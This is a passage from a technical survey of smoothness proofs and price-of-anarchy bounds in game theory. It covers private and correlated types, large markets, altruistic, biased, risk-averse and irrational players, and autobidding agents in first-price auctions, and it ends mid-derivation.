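
$$\sum_i \Pi_i(t_i; a_i^*(t), a_{-i}) \ge \lambda \cdot W(t; a^*(t)) - \mu \cdot W(w; a).$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Player $i$ draws $w_{-i}$ from the prior and considers switching to $a_i^*(t_i, w_{-i})$. At equilibrium this can't help on average, so
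$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi_i(t_i; \beta(t))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\Pi_i(t_i; a_i^*(t_i, w_{-i}), \beta_{-i}(t_{-i}))\big].$$
2. If types are independent, the real types $t_{-i}$ and the imaginary types $w_{-i}$ have the same distribution, and neither depends on $t_i$. We can therefore swap them without changing the average, and the right side becomes
$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi_i(t_i; a_i^*(t), \beta_{-i}(w_{-i}))\big].$$
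3. Independence also lets us use one draw $w$ for all the players. They now all switch to the same plan $a^*(t)$ against the same actions $\beta(w)$, so we can add up their payoffs and apply the smoothness condition. Expected welfare at equilibrium is at least
$$\lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[W(t; a^*(t))\big] - \mu \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[W(w; \beta(w))\big].$$

The last expectation is the equilibrium welfare again, because $w$ has the same distribution as $t$. Rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$, the same as with full information.

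### Two bidders and one item

In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are drawn uniformly, the smoothness proof for full information has the higher-value bidder bid half their value and the other bid 0. With private values, the proof has a bidder with value $v$ replace the rival's unknown value with a random draw, then bid $v/2$ if the draw is below $v$ and 0 otherwise.

A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4 with probability 0.8. The real rival bids half their value, so a bid of 0.4 wins with probability 0.8, and winning earns 0.4. The switch therefore earns $0.8 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.4 = 0.256$ on average, less than the 0.32 from always bidding 0.4. For a general $v$ the switch earns $v^3/2$, which averages 1/8 over all values, so the two bidders' switches earn 1/4 in total.

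After the swap, the bidder with the higher real value tries for the item against a rival bid set by an independent draw. If that value is $M$, the bidder bids $M/2$, wins with probability $M$ and earns $M/2$ on winning. The expected gain is $M^2/2$, which again averages 1/4.

The optimal welfare is 2/3 on average and revenue is 1/3, so $(1/2, 1)$-smoothness requires the bidders' payoffs from switching to total at least $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = 0$. Their equilibrium payoffs must therefore total at least 0. Adding the revenue gives welfare of at least 1/3, half the optimum. The actual payoffs total 1/3, so welfare is 2/3, which equals the optimum.

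### Why the condition mentions two type profiles

After the swap, the plan is for types $t$ and the current actions are for types $w$. If we knew only that the game was smooth for each fixed $t$, the last term would be $\mu \cdot W(t; \beta(w))$, the welfare when players of types $t$ take actions meant for types $w$. That is not the equilibrium welfare, so we could not complete the proof.

In auctions this problem doesn't arise if the last term is revenue, as in the definition of Syrgkanis and Tardos, because revenue depends only on the bids. So every bound that follows from their inequality, including 1.58 for simultaneous first-price auctions, also holds for independent private valuations.

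Syrgkanis solved the problem another way for games in which every type has the same available actions and welfare is the sum of the payoffs. His proof uses the equilibrium condition a second time. A player of type $t_i$ can't gain by acting as if it had type $w_i$, so $W(t; \beta(w))$ is on average at most the equilibrium welfare. Smoothness for each fixed $t$ is then enough to prove the bound.

In a road network, though, a driver's destination determines which routes are available, so a driver can't act like someone who is going elsewhere. We therefore need the condition with two type profiles. Affine congestion games satisfy it with the usual pair $(5/3, 1/3)$, because the lemma about whole numbers holds for any two loads on a road, even loads from drivers with different destinations. The price of anarchy is therefore still at most 5/2 when origins and destinations are private. If drivers'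 amounts of traffic are private too, the bound is about 2.62, the same as when everyone knows them.

These bounds are also still tight, since a game with full information is the special case in which each player has only one possible type. In the worst case, then, hiding independent types from the players of these games costs nothing. (In a single game it can cost a lot or even help.)

The results for learners also partly carry over. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos showed in 2015 that the bound still holds for no-regret bidders whose valuations change at random every round. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) extends it to a class of equilibria in which players report their types to a mediator, who then recommends actions.

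### When types are correlated

Roughgarden gives an example in which the theorem's bound fails because the players' types are correlated. There are 100 players and 110 roads, and a player's cost on a road is the number of players using it. Ten roads are chosen at random to be shared, and each of the other 100 is assigned to a different player. Each player may use any of the ten shared roads or their own, but sees only a list of these 11 roads and can't tell which one is theirs alone.

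A planner who knew all the lists would send each player to their own road, for a total cost of 100. In equilibrium, each player picks one of their 11 roads at random. A player who lands on a shared road meets nine others on average and has an expected cost of 10, so the expected total is about 918. With $n$ players and $\sqrt n$ shared roads, the ratio of equilibrium cost to the planner's cost grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, even though the game is $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth.

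Sampling doesn't help these players. To draw types for the others that fit their own list, a player has to guess which ten roads are shared, and all 11 guesses are equally likely. The switch is then the same random choice the player makes in equilibrium. The proof fails at step 3 because, if types are correlated, each player has to draw $w_{-i}$ from a distribution that depends on their own type, and in general no single draw $w$ works for every player.

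But the main cause of this loss is that players don't know each other's types, not that they are selfish. Whatever rule a player follows, the road it chooses is a shared one with probability 10/11. Even if all the players wanted to minimise the total cost, they couldn't get it below about 835 without exchanging information. *The power of mediators* (2025) points out that, in general, the price of anarchy for Bayes-Nash equilibria is at least the loss that comes from each player acting on its own type alone. In valid utility games with correlated types, this loss can also grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

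The bound does survive correlation if each player's switch depends only on its own type. In a first-price auction of one item, we can have every bidder switch to bidding half their value, instead of only the highest-value bidder. Nobody can lose money by doing so, and the highest-value bidder still earns at least half their value minus the revenue. Each bidder needs to know only their own value, so the proof doesn't use independence. The random bid behind the 1.58 bound works in the same way, and 1.58 is exact when values may be correlated.

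Search engines' auctions for advertising slots are another such case. In the generalised second-price auction, slots go to bidders in order of their bids, with the best slot going to the highest bidder, and each bidder pays the next-highest bid for every click. Brendan Lucier and Renato Paes Leme proved a bound of 4 by considering what each player would gain by switching to a bid of half their value, assuming that nobody bids above their value. Later work lowered the bound to about 2.92, which also holds for correlated values. In simultaneous second-price auctions, by contrast, the price of anarchy is at most 2 for independent submodular valuations but can grow as a power of the number of items when valuations are correlated.

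### The exact loss for one item

A smoothness proof for the first-price auction never uses the independence of the bidders' values, so its bound can't be lower than the worst case for correlated ones. With independent values, the exact price of anarchy is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2-1} \approx 1.16,$$

as Jin and Lu proved. Before their result, Darrell Hoy, Samuel Taggart and Zihe Wang had added an argument from independence to the smoothness method and lowered the bound from 1.58 to 1.35. The worst known example had a ratio of 1.15.

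Jin and Lu give a small example of how the loss arises. Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 1, so Alice should always win. If she made the same bid below 1 every time, Bob could often slightly outbid her, so she randomises her bid between 1/2 and 3/4. When Bob's value is 3/4, he bids 2/3 and wins 55% of the time. The optimum is about 1.04 times the welfare of this equilibrium. If Alice's value were 2, there would be an equilibrium with no loss, in which she bids 1 and always wins.

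To find the worst case, Jin and Lu don't look for clever switches. They search over distributions of bids instead of values and strategies. One set of values can have many equilibria, usually without a formula, but at equilibrium the bid distributions nearly determine the values behind them. Let $G_i(b)$ be the probability that all of bidder $i$'s rivals bid at most $b$. A bidder with value $v$ chooses $b$ to maximise $(v-b)\,G_i(b)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

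$$v = b + \frac{G_i(b)}{G_i'(b)}.$$

With two players whose values are uniform, $G_i(b) = 2b$, and the formula correctly gives $v = 2b$. Writing $G_i$ as the product of the rivals' separate bid distributions assumes independence.

Jin and Lu then simplify any given auction step by step without reducing its loss, apart from an arbitrarily small error. They first approximate each bidder's value with a step function of the bid. They rearrange the pieces so that one bidder has the highest value at every bid, and then remove the steps in that bidder's function one at a time. For each removal, they consider two candidate auctions and prove that at least one is as inefficient as the auction they started from.

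In the end the top bidder has a single fixed value, and Jin and Lu replace all the others with a crowd of identical weak bidders. Each weak bidder has almost no chance of winning, but together they win often enough to lower welfare. Only the distribution of the top bidder's bids is still unknown. The worst distribution solves a differential equation, which gives the $e^2$ in the formula.

In first-price auctions, the best equilibrium can be as bad as the worst, with a ratio of 1.16 for independent values and 1.58 for correlated ones. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022) shows this by slightly changing the worst-case auctions so that each has only one equilibrium.

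The lower figure for independent values, 1.16, applies to a narrower set of outcomes than the smoothness bound. In a coarse correlated equilibrium the loss can reach 1.58 even when everyone's value is public, so low regret alone doesn't guarantee 1.16. For correlated equilibria with independent values, Jin and Lu showed only that the exact ratio lies between 1.16 and 1.58.

Two recent papers give conditions under which the bound of 1.58 is too pessimistic. *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply* (2026) shows that the worst-case rival bids behind this bound do not arise in equilibrium if the density of the bidders' values has a suitable lower bound. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives better bounds for markets in which AI agents bid for tasks, under conditions such as weak dependence between the agents' values.

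### When there are many players

A single bidder in a large market has little influence on prices, which can make the loss shrink as the market grows. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) showed that whether it shrinks depends on how the market grows.

In one example, from the economist Jeroen Swinkels, $k$ bidders compete for $k$ units of a good in a uniform-price auction, where winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit. Each bidder wants up to two units and draws two numbers between 2 and 3. The larger number is the bidder's value for a first unit, and the smaller is their value for a second.

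Suppose everyone bids their true value for a first unit and 0 for a second. Each bidder then gets one unit for free. To win a second, a bidder would have to bid at least 2, which would raise the price of both units to at least 2. The bidder would pay at least 4 to gain a unit worth at most 3, so these bids are an equilibrium. Average welfare is about 2.67 per unit. The optimum approaches 2.75 as $k$ grows, so about 3% is lost however large the market becomes.

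The equilibrium depends on each bidder knowing exactly how many rivals there are. Feldman and colleagues therefore assume that each bidder has a small fixed probability of not turning up. The number of bids above any given level is then uncertain, and in a large market one extra bid barely changes the expected price.

To turn this into a bound, they call a sequence of auctions $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth in the large if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the smoothness inequality holds with $\lambda(1-\varepsilon)$ in place of $\lambda$ once there are enough bidders. The price of anarchy is then at most $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$ in the limit. The proof for uniform-price auctions replaces each bidder's utility with what they would get if their bids had no effect on the price. The error shrinks as the market grows, and the simplified utilities satisfy the inequality with $\lambda = \mu = 1$. Bidders don't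 know who will turn up, so the proof again uses sampling, with each bidder drawing an imaginary list of arrivals and bidding for what the planner would give them if the list were right.

As a result, the price of anarchy tends to 1, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ bidders. This holds for several goods sold at once, as long as the supply of each grows with $n$ and no bidder wants more than a fixed number of units. It holds even if the goods are worth more together than apart, though small auctions can then be very inefficient. Random supply can't replace random arrivals, because when bidders don't know which good will be plentiful, some compete for the wrong one, and a constant fraction of the welfare can be lost however large the auction is.

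In a road network, increasing the number of drivers is enough to improve the bound. Suppose $n$ drivers each control a fraction $1/n$ of the traffic, and replace each driver's cost with what it would be if they added nothing to the delay on their own route. With affine costs whose slopes stay above some positive number, the game is $(1, 1/4)$-smooth in the large. The bound falls from 5/2 towards 4/3, and its gap from 4/3 shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

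## What if players differ in altruism, bias or rationality?

Every player so far has tried to minimise its own true cost or maximise its own payoff. But drivers may also care about the delay they cause to others, or misjudge how busy a road is, and some players may have no sensible aim. Such players may not switch to $s_i^*$ even when switching would lower their cost. The step $C_i(s) \le C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})$ can then fail, so the proof has to start from the comparison the player actually makes.

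### Players who care about the total

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, gave each player an altruism level $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. Player $i$ minimises

$$(1-\alpha_i)\,C_i(s) + \alpha_i\,C(s),$$

so a player with $\alpha_i = 0$ is selfish and one with $\alpha_i = 1$ cares only about the social cost. The price of anarchy still compares true social costs.

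Ordinary smoothness doesn't fit these new objectives because they add up to more than $C(s)$, as players' costs do when they pay tolls. Write $C_{-i}(s) = C(s) - C_i(s)$ for the cost to everyone else. Player $i$'s objective is then $C_i(s) + \alpha_i C_{-i}(s)$, and at an equilibrium

$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) + \alpha_i\big[C_{-i}(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - C_{-i}(s)\big].$$

The square bracket is the harm that the switch does to the others. Adding up over the players leaves $C(s)$ on the left, so the usual bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ follows if, for every $s$ and $s^*$,

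$$\sum_{i=1}^k \Big(C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) + \alpha_i\big[C_{-i}(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - C_{-i}(s)\big]\Big) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s).$$

The bound covers coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret play, with regret measured by the players' altruistic objectives.

If everyone has the same altruism level $\alpha$, the price of anarchy of affine congestion games is exactly

$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha},$$

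which rises from 5/2 for selfish players to 3 for completely altruistic ones. Caragiannis and colleagues had proved this upper bound for pure equilibria, and Chen and colleagues noticed that the proof was a smoothness argument.

Altruism can do damage, as the three-player game with small and large strategies shows. Let each $u_i$ cost each of its users $x$ and each $v_i$ cost each of its users $2x$, where $x$ is the number of users. If everyone plays small, each player pays 3 and the total is 9. If everyone plays large, each pays $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$ and the total is 27. A selfish player would then switch to the small strategy, which costs only $2 + 6 = 8$. The switch saves the other players 4 on the two crowded resources the player leaves, but costs them 5 on the resources the player joins. The total stays at 27, so a completely altruistic player has no reason to switch, and the ratio of the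 large total to the small total is $27/9 = 3$.

An altruistic player can therefore reject a switch that would have moved the players out of a bad outcome. When everyone is completely altruistic, the pure equilibria are the outcomes that no single player can improve by switching, and these can be far from optimal. Complete altruism leads to the same choices as a toll equal to the delay a driver causes to others, so that toll also has a worst case of 3.

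By contrast, the best equilibrium gets better as altruism increases. If all players have the same altruism level $\alpha$, its cost is at most $2/(1+\alpha)$ times the optimum, so complete altruists ($\alpha = 1$) could do as well as a planner if somebody steered them to the right equilibrium.

### When altruism levels differ

For players with different altruism levels, Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound that depends only on the highest level $\hat\alpha$ and the lowest level $\check\alpha$. For affine congestion games it is

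$$\frac{5 + 2\hat\alpha + 2\check\alpha}{2 - \hat\alpha + 2\check\alpha}.$$

If every player has altruism level 0.5, the bound is 2.8. If levels range from 0.4 to 0.6, it is about 3.18, and if they range from 0 to 1, it is 7. The bound of 7 is far above the 5/2 for selfish players and the 3 for complete altruists, but it may overstate the loss because the proof treats each player as having both the highest and the lowest level at once. It uses the highest to weigh the harm a player does by joining a resource and the lowest to weigh the relief the player brings by leaving one. In the known examples that match the bound, all players have the same level.

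On parallel links with affine costs, altruism lowers the price of anarchy for pure equilibria. It is $4/(3+\alpha)$ when all players have the same altruism level $\alpha$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the players are completely altruistic and the rest are selfish, it is at most $(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha)$, or 1.2 for an even mix. No smoothness proof can show this improvement, because smoothness bounds also apply to randomised equilibria, whose cost can still be close to twice the optimum whatever the altruism levels.

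In valid utility games, altruism makes no difference to the worst case. The payoff version of the inequality asks for a lower bound on

$$(1-\alpha_i)\,\Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) + \alpha_i\big[W(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - W(s) + \Pi_i(s)\big],$$

summed over the players. A player's payoff is always at least what it adds to welfare. Both $\Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})$ and the square bracket are therefore at least the value that $s_i^*$ adds to the other players' sites, and so is any weighted average of the two. The levels $\alpha_i$ drop out, and the rest of the proof gives a bound of 2 for any mix of players.

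The bound is tight for every mix. Suppose two sites are each worth 1 if open. Firm 1 must open one of them and always earns 1. Firm 2 can open site 1 or stay out, and earns 1 only if it opens site 1 while firm 1 is at site 2. If firm 1 is at site 1 and firm 2 stays out, neither can raise its own payoff or the total by moving alone. Welfare is then 1, but it would be 2 if firm 1 moved to site 2 and firm 2 opened site 1.

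Altruism does the most damage in cost-sharing games, where the users of a facility split a fixed cost equally. With $n$ selfish players, the total cost at equilibrium can be $n$ times the optimum. Chen and colleagues proved that the bound with altruism is $n/(1-\hat\alpha)$, and that it is tight when all players have the same level of altruism. For example, suppose ten players with $\alpha = 1/2$ share a facility that costs 20, when they could all use another that costs 1. A player who moved alone would save 1, but the total would rise from 20 to 21 because the others would still need the old facility. The player weighs these two effects equally and so has no reason to move, which makes the ratio 20. Complete altruists would stay however much the shared facility cost, so for them the ratio has no upper limit.

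The altruistic terms often make such proofs laborious. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) gives a usually simpler method that uses the smoothness of a related class of games.

### Drivers who misjudge the roads

In *Playing the Wrong Game*, Meir and Parkes (2014) studied drivers who are each a negligible part of the traffic and who choose routes by a perceived cost $\hat c(x)$ instead of the true cost $c(x)$. A cautious driver, for instance, might plan for $\kappa$ times the expected traffic, so that $\hat c(x) = c(\kappa x)$. The social cost still uses the true costs.

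The price of anarchy can be unbounded even when the true costs $c$ and the perceived costs $\hat c$ are each smooth. Suppose one road always costs 1 and another costs $x/10$ when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses it. Drivers who plan for 20 times the actual traffic expect the second road to cost $2x$, so they split evenly, at an average true cost of 0.525. If they all took the second road, the average would be 0.1, so the ratio is 5.25. If drivers plan for $\kappa$ times the actual traffic and the second road costs $2x/\kappa$, they still split evenly, and the ratio grows without limit as $\kappa$ rises, although true and perceived costs are both affine.

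The condition therefore has to combine the two costs:

$$x\,c(x) + (x^* - x)\,\hat c(x) \le \lambda\,x^*\,c(x^*) + \mu\,x\,c(x).$$

The first term on the left side is the road's true cost at its current load $x$. The second is the change in load, $x^*-x$, times the current perceived cost per driver, where $x^*$ is the planned load. If all drivers have the same bias, the second terms sum to at least zero at an equilibrium, because no driver perceives a lower-cost route. The true social cost is then at most the sum of the left sides, and the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ follows.

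A bias can also reduce inefficiency. With affine costs and $\kappa$ between 1 and 2, the bound is $4/(\kappa(4-\kappa))$, which falls from 4/3 to 1 as $\kappa$ increases. At $\kappa = 2$, drivers perceive $ax + b$ as $2ax + b$, which is the true delay plus the delay they cause to others, so they behave as they would under an optimal toll. For $\kappa$ above 2, the bound is $\kappa^2/(4\kappa-4)$, which is 5.26 at $\kappa = 20$, close to the 5.25 in the example.

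In a mixed population, drivers with one bias can crowd the roads that drivers with another bias want to use. Meir and Parkes showed that this harm is limited in series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side, with no shortcuts between parallel routes. In these networks, a group's perceived cost is never higher than it would be if all drivers shared that group's bias.

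To see why, suppose the cost were higher. Then every route used in the single-bias case contains a road that is now busier. Some of these busier roads form a minimal barrier between the start and the destination. In the single-bias case all the traffic crosses this barrier at least once, so its roads together now carry more than the total traffic. Some driver must therefore cross the barrier twice, which is impossible in a series-parallel network.

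The result lets each group have its own pair $(\lambda_i, \mu_i)$. Suppose everyone travels between the same two points, true and perceived costs are affine, and a fraction $p_i$ of drivers has bias $i$. Then

$$C(s) \le \frac{16}{3}\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{1-\mu_i}\;C(s^*).$$

Unbiased drivers get a better guarantee, since their average cost is at most 4/3 of the optimal average, whatever the other drivers believe. If 90% of drivers are unbiased and 10% plan for 20 times the traffic, the two results together give a bound of about 4. The factor 16/3, which comes from treating the groups separately, makes the bound much looser. If every driver planned for 20 times the traffic, the formula would give 28, compared with 5.26 from the single-bias proof. In networks with shortcuts, the bound is larger still, by a factor that depends on how many parallel routes a single trip can cut across.

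For small errors, a bound holds in any network. It requires $\hat c \le (1+\delta)c$ and $c \le (1+\delta)\hat c$, so drivers overestimate or underestimate costs by a factor of at most $1+\delta$. With affine costs and $\delta = 0.1$, the price of anarchy is at most 1.61 if everyone makes the same error and 2.93 if errors differ. The second bound depends on the largest error in the population, however few drivers make it.

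### Bidders who dislike risk

*Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (Kesselheim and Kodric, 2018) models bidders whose risk aversion affects both how they bid and how much welfare an outcome has.

A bidder who receives value $v$ and pays $p$ has utility $v$ when $p = 0$ and 0 when $p = v$. The utility is at least $v - p$ for payments between 0 and $v$, and at most $v - p$ for payments above $v$. This bidder is less sensitive to a payment that still leaves a profit and may suffer more from a loss. Welfare is the sum of these utilities plus revenue. Since a bidder's utility is at most $v$, and a payment above $v$ can't raise welfare, the optimal welfare is at most twice the highest total value.

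Now suppose the switches in a smoothness proof never risk a loss. Each switch is then worth at least as much to a risk-averse bidder as to an ordinary one, so

$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu\,R(b).$$

If players differ in altruism, bias or rationality, the bound on the price of anarchy at most doubles. For a first-price auction it rises from 1.58 to 3.16, because the random bid used in the proof is always below the bidder's value. Second-price auctions also keep a constant bound if bidders don't overbid.

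Kesselheim and Kodric showed that the price of anarchy of the all-pay auction is unbounded when bidders are risk-averse, even with only three bidders. Bidders in this auction pay their bids even if they lose. In the example, two bidders usually have values below 1 but occasionally have values as high as some large number $M$, and then they bid high. The third bidder always has a value of $\tfrac13\ln(M/2)$. No sensible bid is certain to win, and the third bidder is so averse to losses that staying out is best. Welfare is then at most 4, while the optimal welfare grows with $M$.

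This failure occurs only with extreme preferences. For the proof to guarantee a ratio of even 2, $M$ must be about $5 \times 10^{10}$, and the third bidder must weigh losses more than $10^{23}$ times as heavily as gains. Limiting how steeply utility changes with money keeps the price of anarchy bounded.

The results also depend on how one models risk aversion. If bidders instead maximise expected utility minus a multiple $\gamma \le 1$ of its standard deviation, the all-pay auction has a constant bound, while correlated equilibria of second-price auctions can be arbitrarily bad when $\gamma = 1$. But this model can imply odd choices. For example, a bidder with $\gamma = 1$ would refuse a free draw that yields 7 with probability 1/6 and 1 otherwise, because its mean of 2 is less than its standard deviation of 2.24.

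### Players who may do anything

Some players may follow no objective that we could put into an inequality. In a valid utility game, let $R$ be the set of rational players and let the others do whatever they like. Let $s$ be an outcome in which no rational player gains by switching, and let $s^*$ be the best plan for the rational players alone, with welfare $W(s^*)$ when nobody else takes part. Roughgarden derives

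$$W(s) \ge \sum_{i \in R} \Pi_i(s) \ge \sum_{i \in R} \Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge W(s^*) - W(s).$$

The first step holds because payoffs are never negative and sum to at most the welfare. The second uses the equilibrium condition for the rational players only. The third follows as in the original proof, where now the irrational players' sites are among those already open and only the rational players add their planned sites. Rearranging gives $W(s) \ge \tfrac12 W(s^*)$.

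If three of ten firms choose their sites at random, total welfare is still at least half of what the other seven could achieve alone. Blum and colleagues had already proved this. The bound also holds on average over repeated play if the rational players have low regret, even if the others change their behaviour every round.

The third step works because an extra site never lowers the total value. In a congestion game, an extra driver raises everyone's delay. Let $C_R(s)$ and $C_I(s)$ be the total costs of the rational and irrational players. With affine costs, the same argument gives

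$$C_R(s) \le \tfrac53\,C(s^*) + \tfrac13\big(C_R(s) + C_I(s)\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_R(s) \le \tfrac52\,C(s^*) + \tfrac12\,C_I(s).$$

The last term cannot be bounded in terms of $C(s^*)$. For example, if a driver has only one available road and its cost equals its load, the driver's cost is 1 when alone but 100 if 99 others take that road for no reason.

### How the proofs handle a mixture

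All these proofs apply the equilibrium condition only to the objective each player acts on. For altruism and bias, this gives the inequality that Chandan and colleagues used for tolls, with delay plus toll replaced by the cost each player acts on. That cost is $C_i + \alpha_i C_{-i}$ for altruists and is based on perceived road costs for biased drivers. For risk-averse bidders, the auction inequality has the same form but uses the new utilities. The proof for irrational players omits their terms from the sum.

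The proofs differ in how they let players vary. Each altruist has their own $\alpha_i$, but one pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ must work for all players, so in affine congestion games the most and least altruistic players determine the bound. Risk-averse bidders can differ freely, because the comparison with ordinary utility holds for each of them separately. Meir and Parkes give each group of drivers its own pair and average the resulting bounds, but their argument relies on tiny players and on the shape of the network. They left open whether separate pairs could also work for players of ordinary size. The same problem arises in auctions where bidders differ in how much they mind paying.

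## How does type-dependent smoothness combine bidders with different objectives?

Most bidders in online advertising auctions are programs, and advertisers give them different objectives. Some programs maximise clicks or sales (value maximisers), while others maximise value minus payment (utility maximisers). Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues extended smoothness to such mixtures in *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2026). They proved a separate inequality for each type of bidder, then took a weighted sum of the inequalities. For a mix of value and utility maximisers in first-price auctions, this gives a bound of 2.19 on the price of anarchy. Giving all bidders the same weight would yield a weaker bound of 3.15.

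### Programs that bid for advertisers

Advertisers used to submit their own bids, for example one for each group of keywords. With automated bidding, the advertiser sets a goal and limits, and a program turns these into a bid for each auction by predicting how well the ad will do. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes the main products. The oldest buys as many clicks as a daily budget allows. A newer one maximises sales while keeping the average cost per sale below a target, and a variant also considers the value of each sale.

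*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 estimate that automated bidding accounts for more than 80% of online advertising traffic. Around the same time, markets for display ads moved from second-price to first-price auctions, and Google's ad exchange switched in September 2019.

Suppose the bidders take part in many first-price auctions at once. Let $V_i$ be the expected value of everything bidder $i$ wins and $P_i$ its expected total payment. The bidder maximises

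$$G_i = V_i - t_i P_i,$$

which Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues call its gain. The number $t_i$, between 0 and 1, is the bidder's payment sensitivity. A bidder with $t = 0$ is a value maximiser and one with $t = 1$ is a utility maximiser. Every bidder also has a return-on-investment (ROI) constraint,

$$P_i \le V_i.$$

Assume for now that nobody has a budget and that sellers set no reserve prices.

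For example, Vera is a value maximiser who bids for two advertising slots, A and B. Slot B is worth 10 to her and is free because no one else wants it. Slot A is worth 1 to her and costs 6. Buying both is within the constraint, because she pays 6 for a total value of 11, so she buys both. A bidder with the same values but a payment sensitivity of $t$ would gain $1 - 6t$ from slot A, so they would not buy it if $t$ were above 1/6.

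The constraint applies to averages. If slot A cost 12, Vera could not buy it every time, but she could use a random bid that wins it 10/11 of the time. Her expected payment and value would then both be about 10.9. As Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues noted in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (2025), an outcome that no bidder can improve with a fixed bid may therefore stop being an equilibrium once random bids are allowed.

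### Targets and liquid welfare

Advertisers rarely set a target of exactly one dollar of value per dollar spent, but we can rescale their values so that the constraint is always $P_i \le V_i$. If an advertiser will pay at most \$20 per sale on average, we count each sale as worth \$20.

Rescaling can also change a bidder's payment sensitivity. Suppose an advertiser maximises sales revenue minus advertising costs, but requires at least two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent. Halving its values turns the constraint into $P_i \le V_i$. To keep its preferences the same, we must also halve its payment sensitivity, from 1 to 1/2. Bidders between the two extremes can therefore be ordinary profit-seekers with a stricter return target.

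The standard constraint has no effect on a utility maximiser, because paying more than $V_i$ would make its gain negative. It matters for bidders with $t$ below 1, who could otherwise overpay and still have a positive gain.

The planner's objective is liquid welfare, the sum over bidders of the smaller of value received and budget. Dobzinski (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, introduced it with Renato Paes Leme as the most revenue that a seller who knew everything about the bidders could collect. If nobody has a budget and we rescale values as above, each bidder can pay up to its full value, so liquid welfare is the total value

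$$W = \sum_i V_i.$$

Revenue can't exceed liquid welfare. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the two are equal when every bidder spends as much as its constraint allows.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, every bidder must now meet its ROI constraint, and no bidder could increase its gain by switching to another bid, fixed or random, that would also meet the constraint. The price of anarchy compares the highest possible liquid welfare, $\mathrm{OPT}$, with liquid welfare at the worst such equilibrium.

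### Payments that no longer cancel

With utility maximisers only, the auction proof adds revenue to the bidders' utilities, and the total is welfare. This doesn't work for value maximisers, whose gain already equals their full value. In general,

$$W = \sum_i (G_i + t_i P_i),$$

so a bidder's payment counts only in proportion to its payment sensitivity.

If all the bidders are value maximisers, the ROI constraint solves the problem. Deng and colleagues consider what happens if each bidder switches to bidding its full value for each item that a planner would give it. The bidder either wins the item and gains its value, or loses because someone else bid at least that much. The switches therefore gain at least $\mathrm{OPT} - R$ in total, where $R$ is expected revenue. Since $W \ge \mathrm{OPT} - R$ at equilibrium and the ROI constraints imply $R \le W$, we get $2W \ge \mathrm{OPT}$, so the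 price of anarchy is at most 2.

The same switch does not help a utility maximiser, who gains nothing by winning an item at its full value. Deng and colleagues note that the argument would work with a bid of half the value, but would then give a bound of only 4.

Mixing bidder types adds another difficulty, because value maximisers may spend their money in auctions that utility maximisers should have won. Suppose Uma is a utility maximiser who values slot A at 6 and slot B at 0. If Vera bids 6 on slot A, Uma can't win it at a profit. Vera then gets both slots, which is the most value she can have, and payments don't matter to her as long as they meet her constraint. This is therefore an equilibrium, and its total value is 11. The optimum gives slot A to Uma and has a total value of 16, so the ratio is about 1.45. All the revenue in the equilibrium is Vera's payment for slot A.

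If Uma switches to a smoothness bid, her inequality subtracts a multiple of the 6 that Vera pays. In the proof for utility maximisers, the winner's payment would offset this amount, but Vera's payment has a coefficient of $t = 0$ in the formula for $W$. The proof therefore has to offset it with part of Vera's value, which her ROI constraint guarantees is at least her payment.

### One smoothness pair for each sensitivity

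Take a single first-price auction, and let the bidder with the highest value $v$ have a payment sensitivity of $t$. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues call this bidder the rightful winner. The auction is $(\lambda_t, \mu_t)$-smooth for sensitivity $t$ if the rightful winner $i$ has a random bid $b_i^*$ such that, for every profile of bids $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_i(b_i^*, b_{-i})\big] \ge \lambda_t\, v - \mu_t\, R(b).$$

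Here $g_i$ is the bidder's value minus $t$ times its payment for a particular set of bids, and $R(b)$ is the winning bid in $b$. As in other smoothness proofs, $b_i^*$ may depend on the bidders' values but not on $b$.

The bid $b_i^*$ must also meet the ROI constraint whatever the others bid, because at equilibrium we know only that a bidder can't gain by switching to bids that meet its constraint. In a first-price auction, this means never bidding above $v$. If $b_i^*$ were sometimes above $v$, a rival could bid above $v$ but low enough to lose to some of those bids. The bidder would then win only with bids above $v$, so every win would cost more than the item is worth.

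**Value maximisers.** Let the rightful winner draw a bid uniformly between 0 and $v$, and let $p \le v$ be the highest rival bid. The bidder wins with probability $1 - p/v$ and gains $v$ from winning, so the expected gain is

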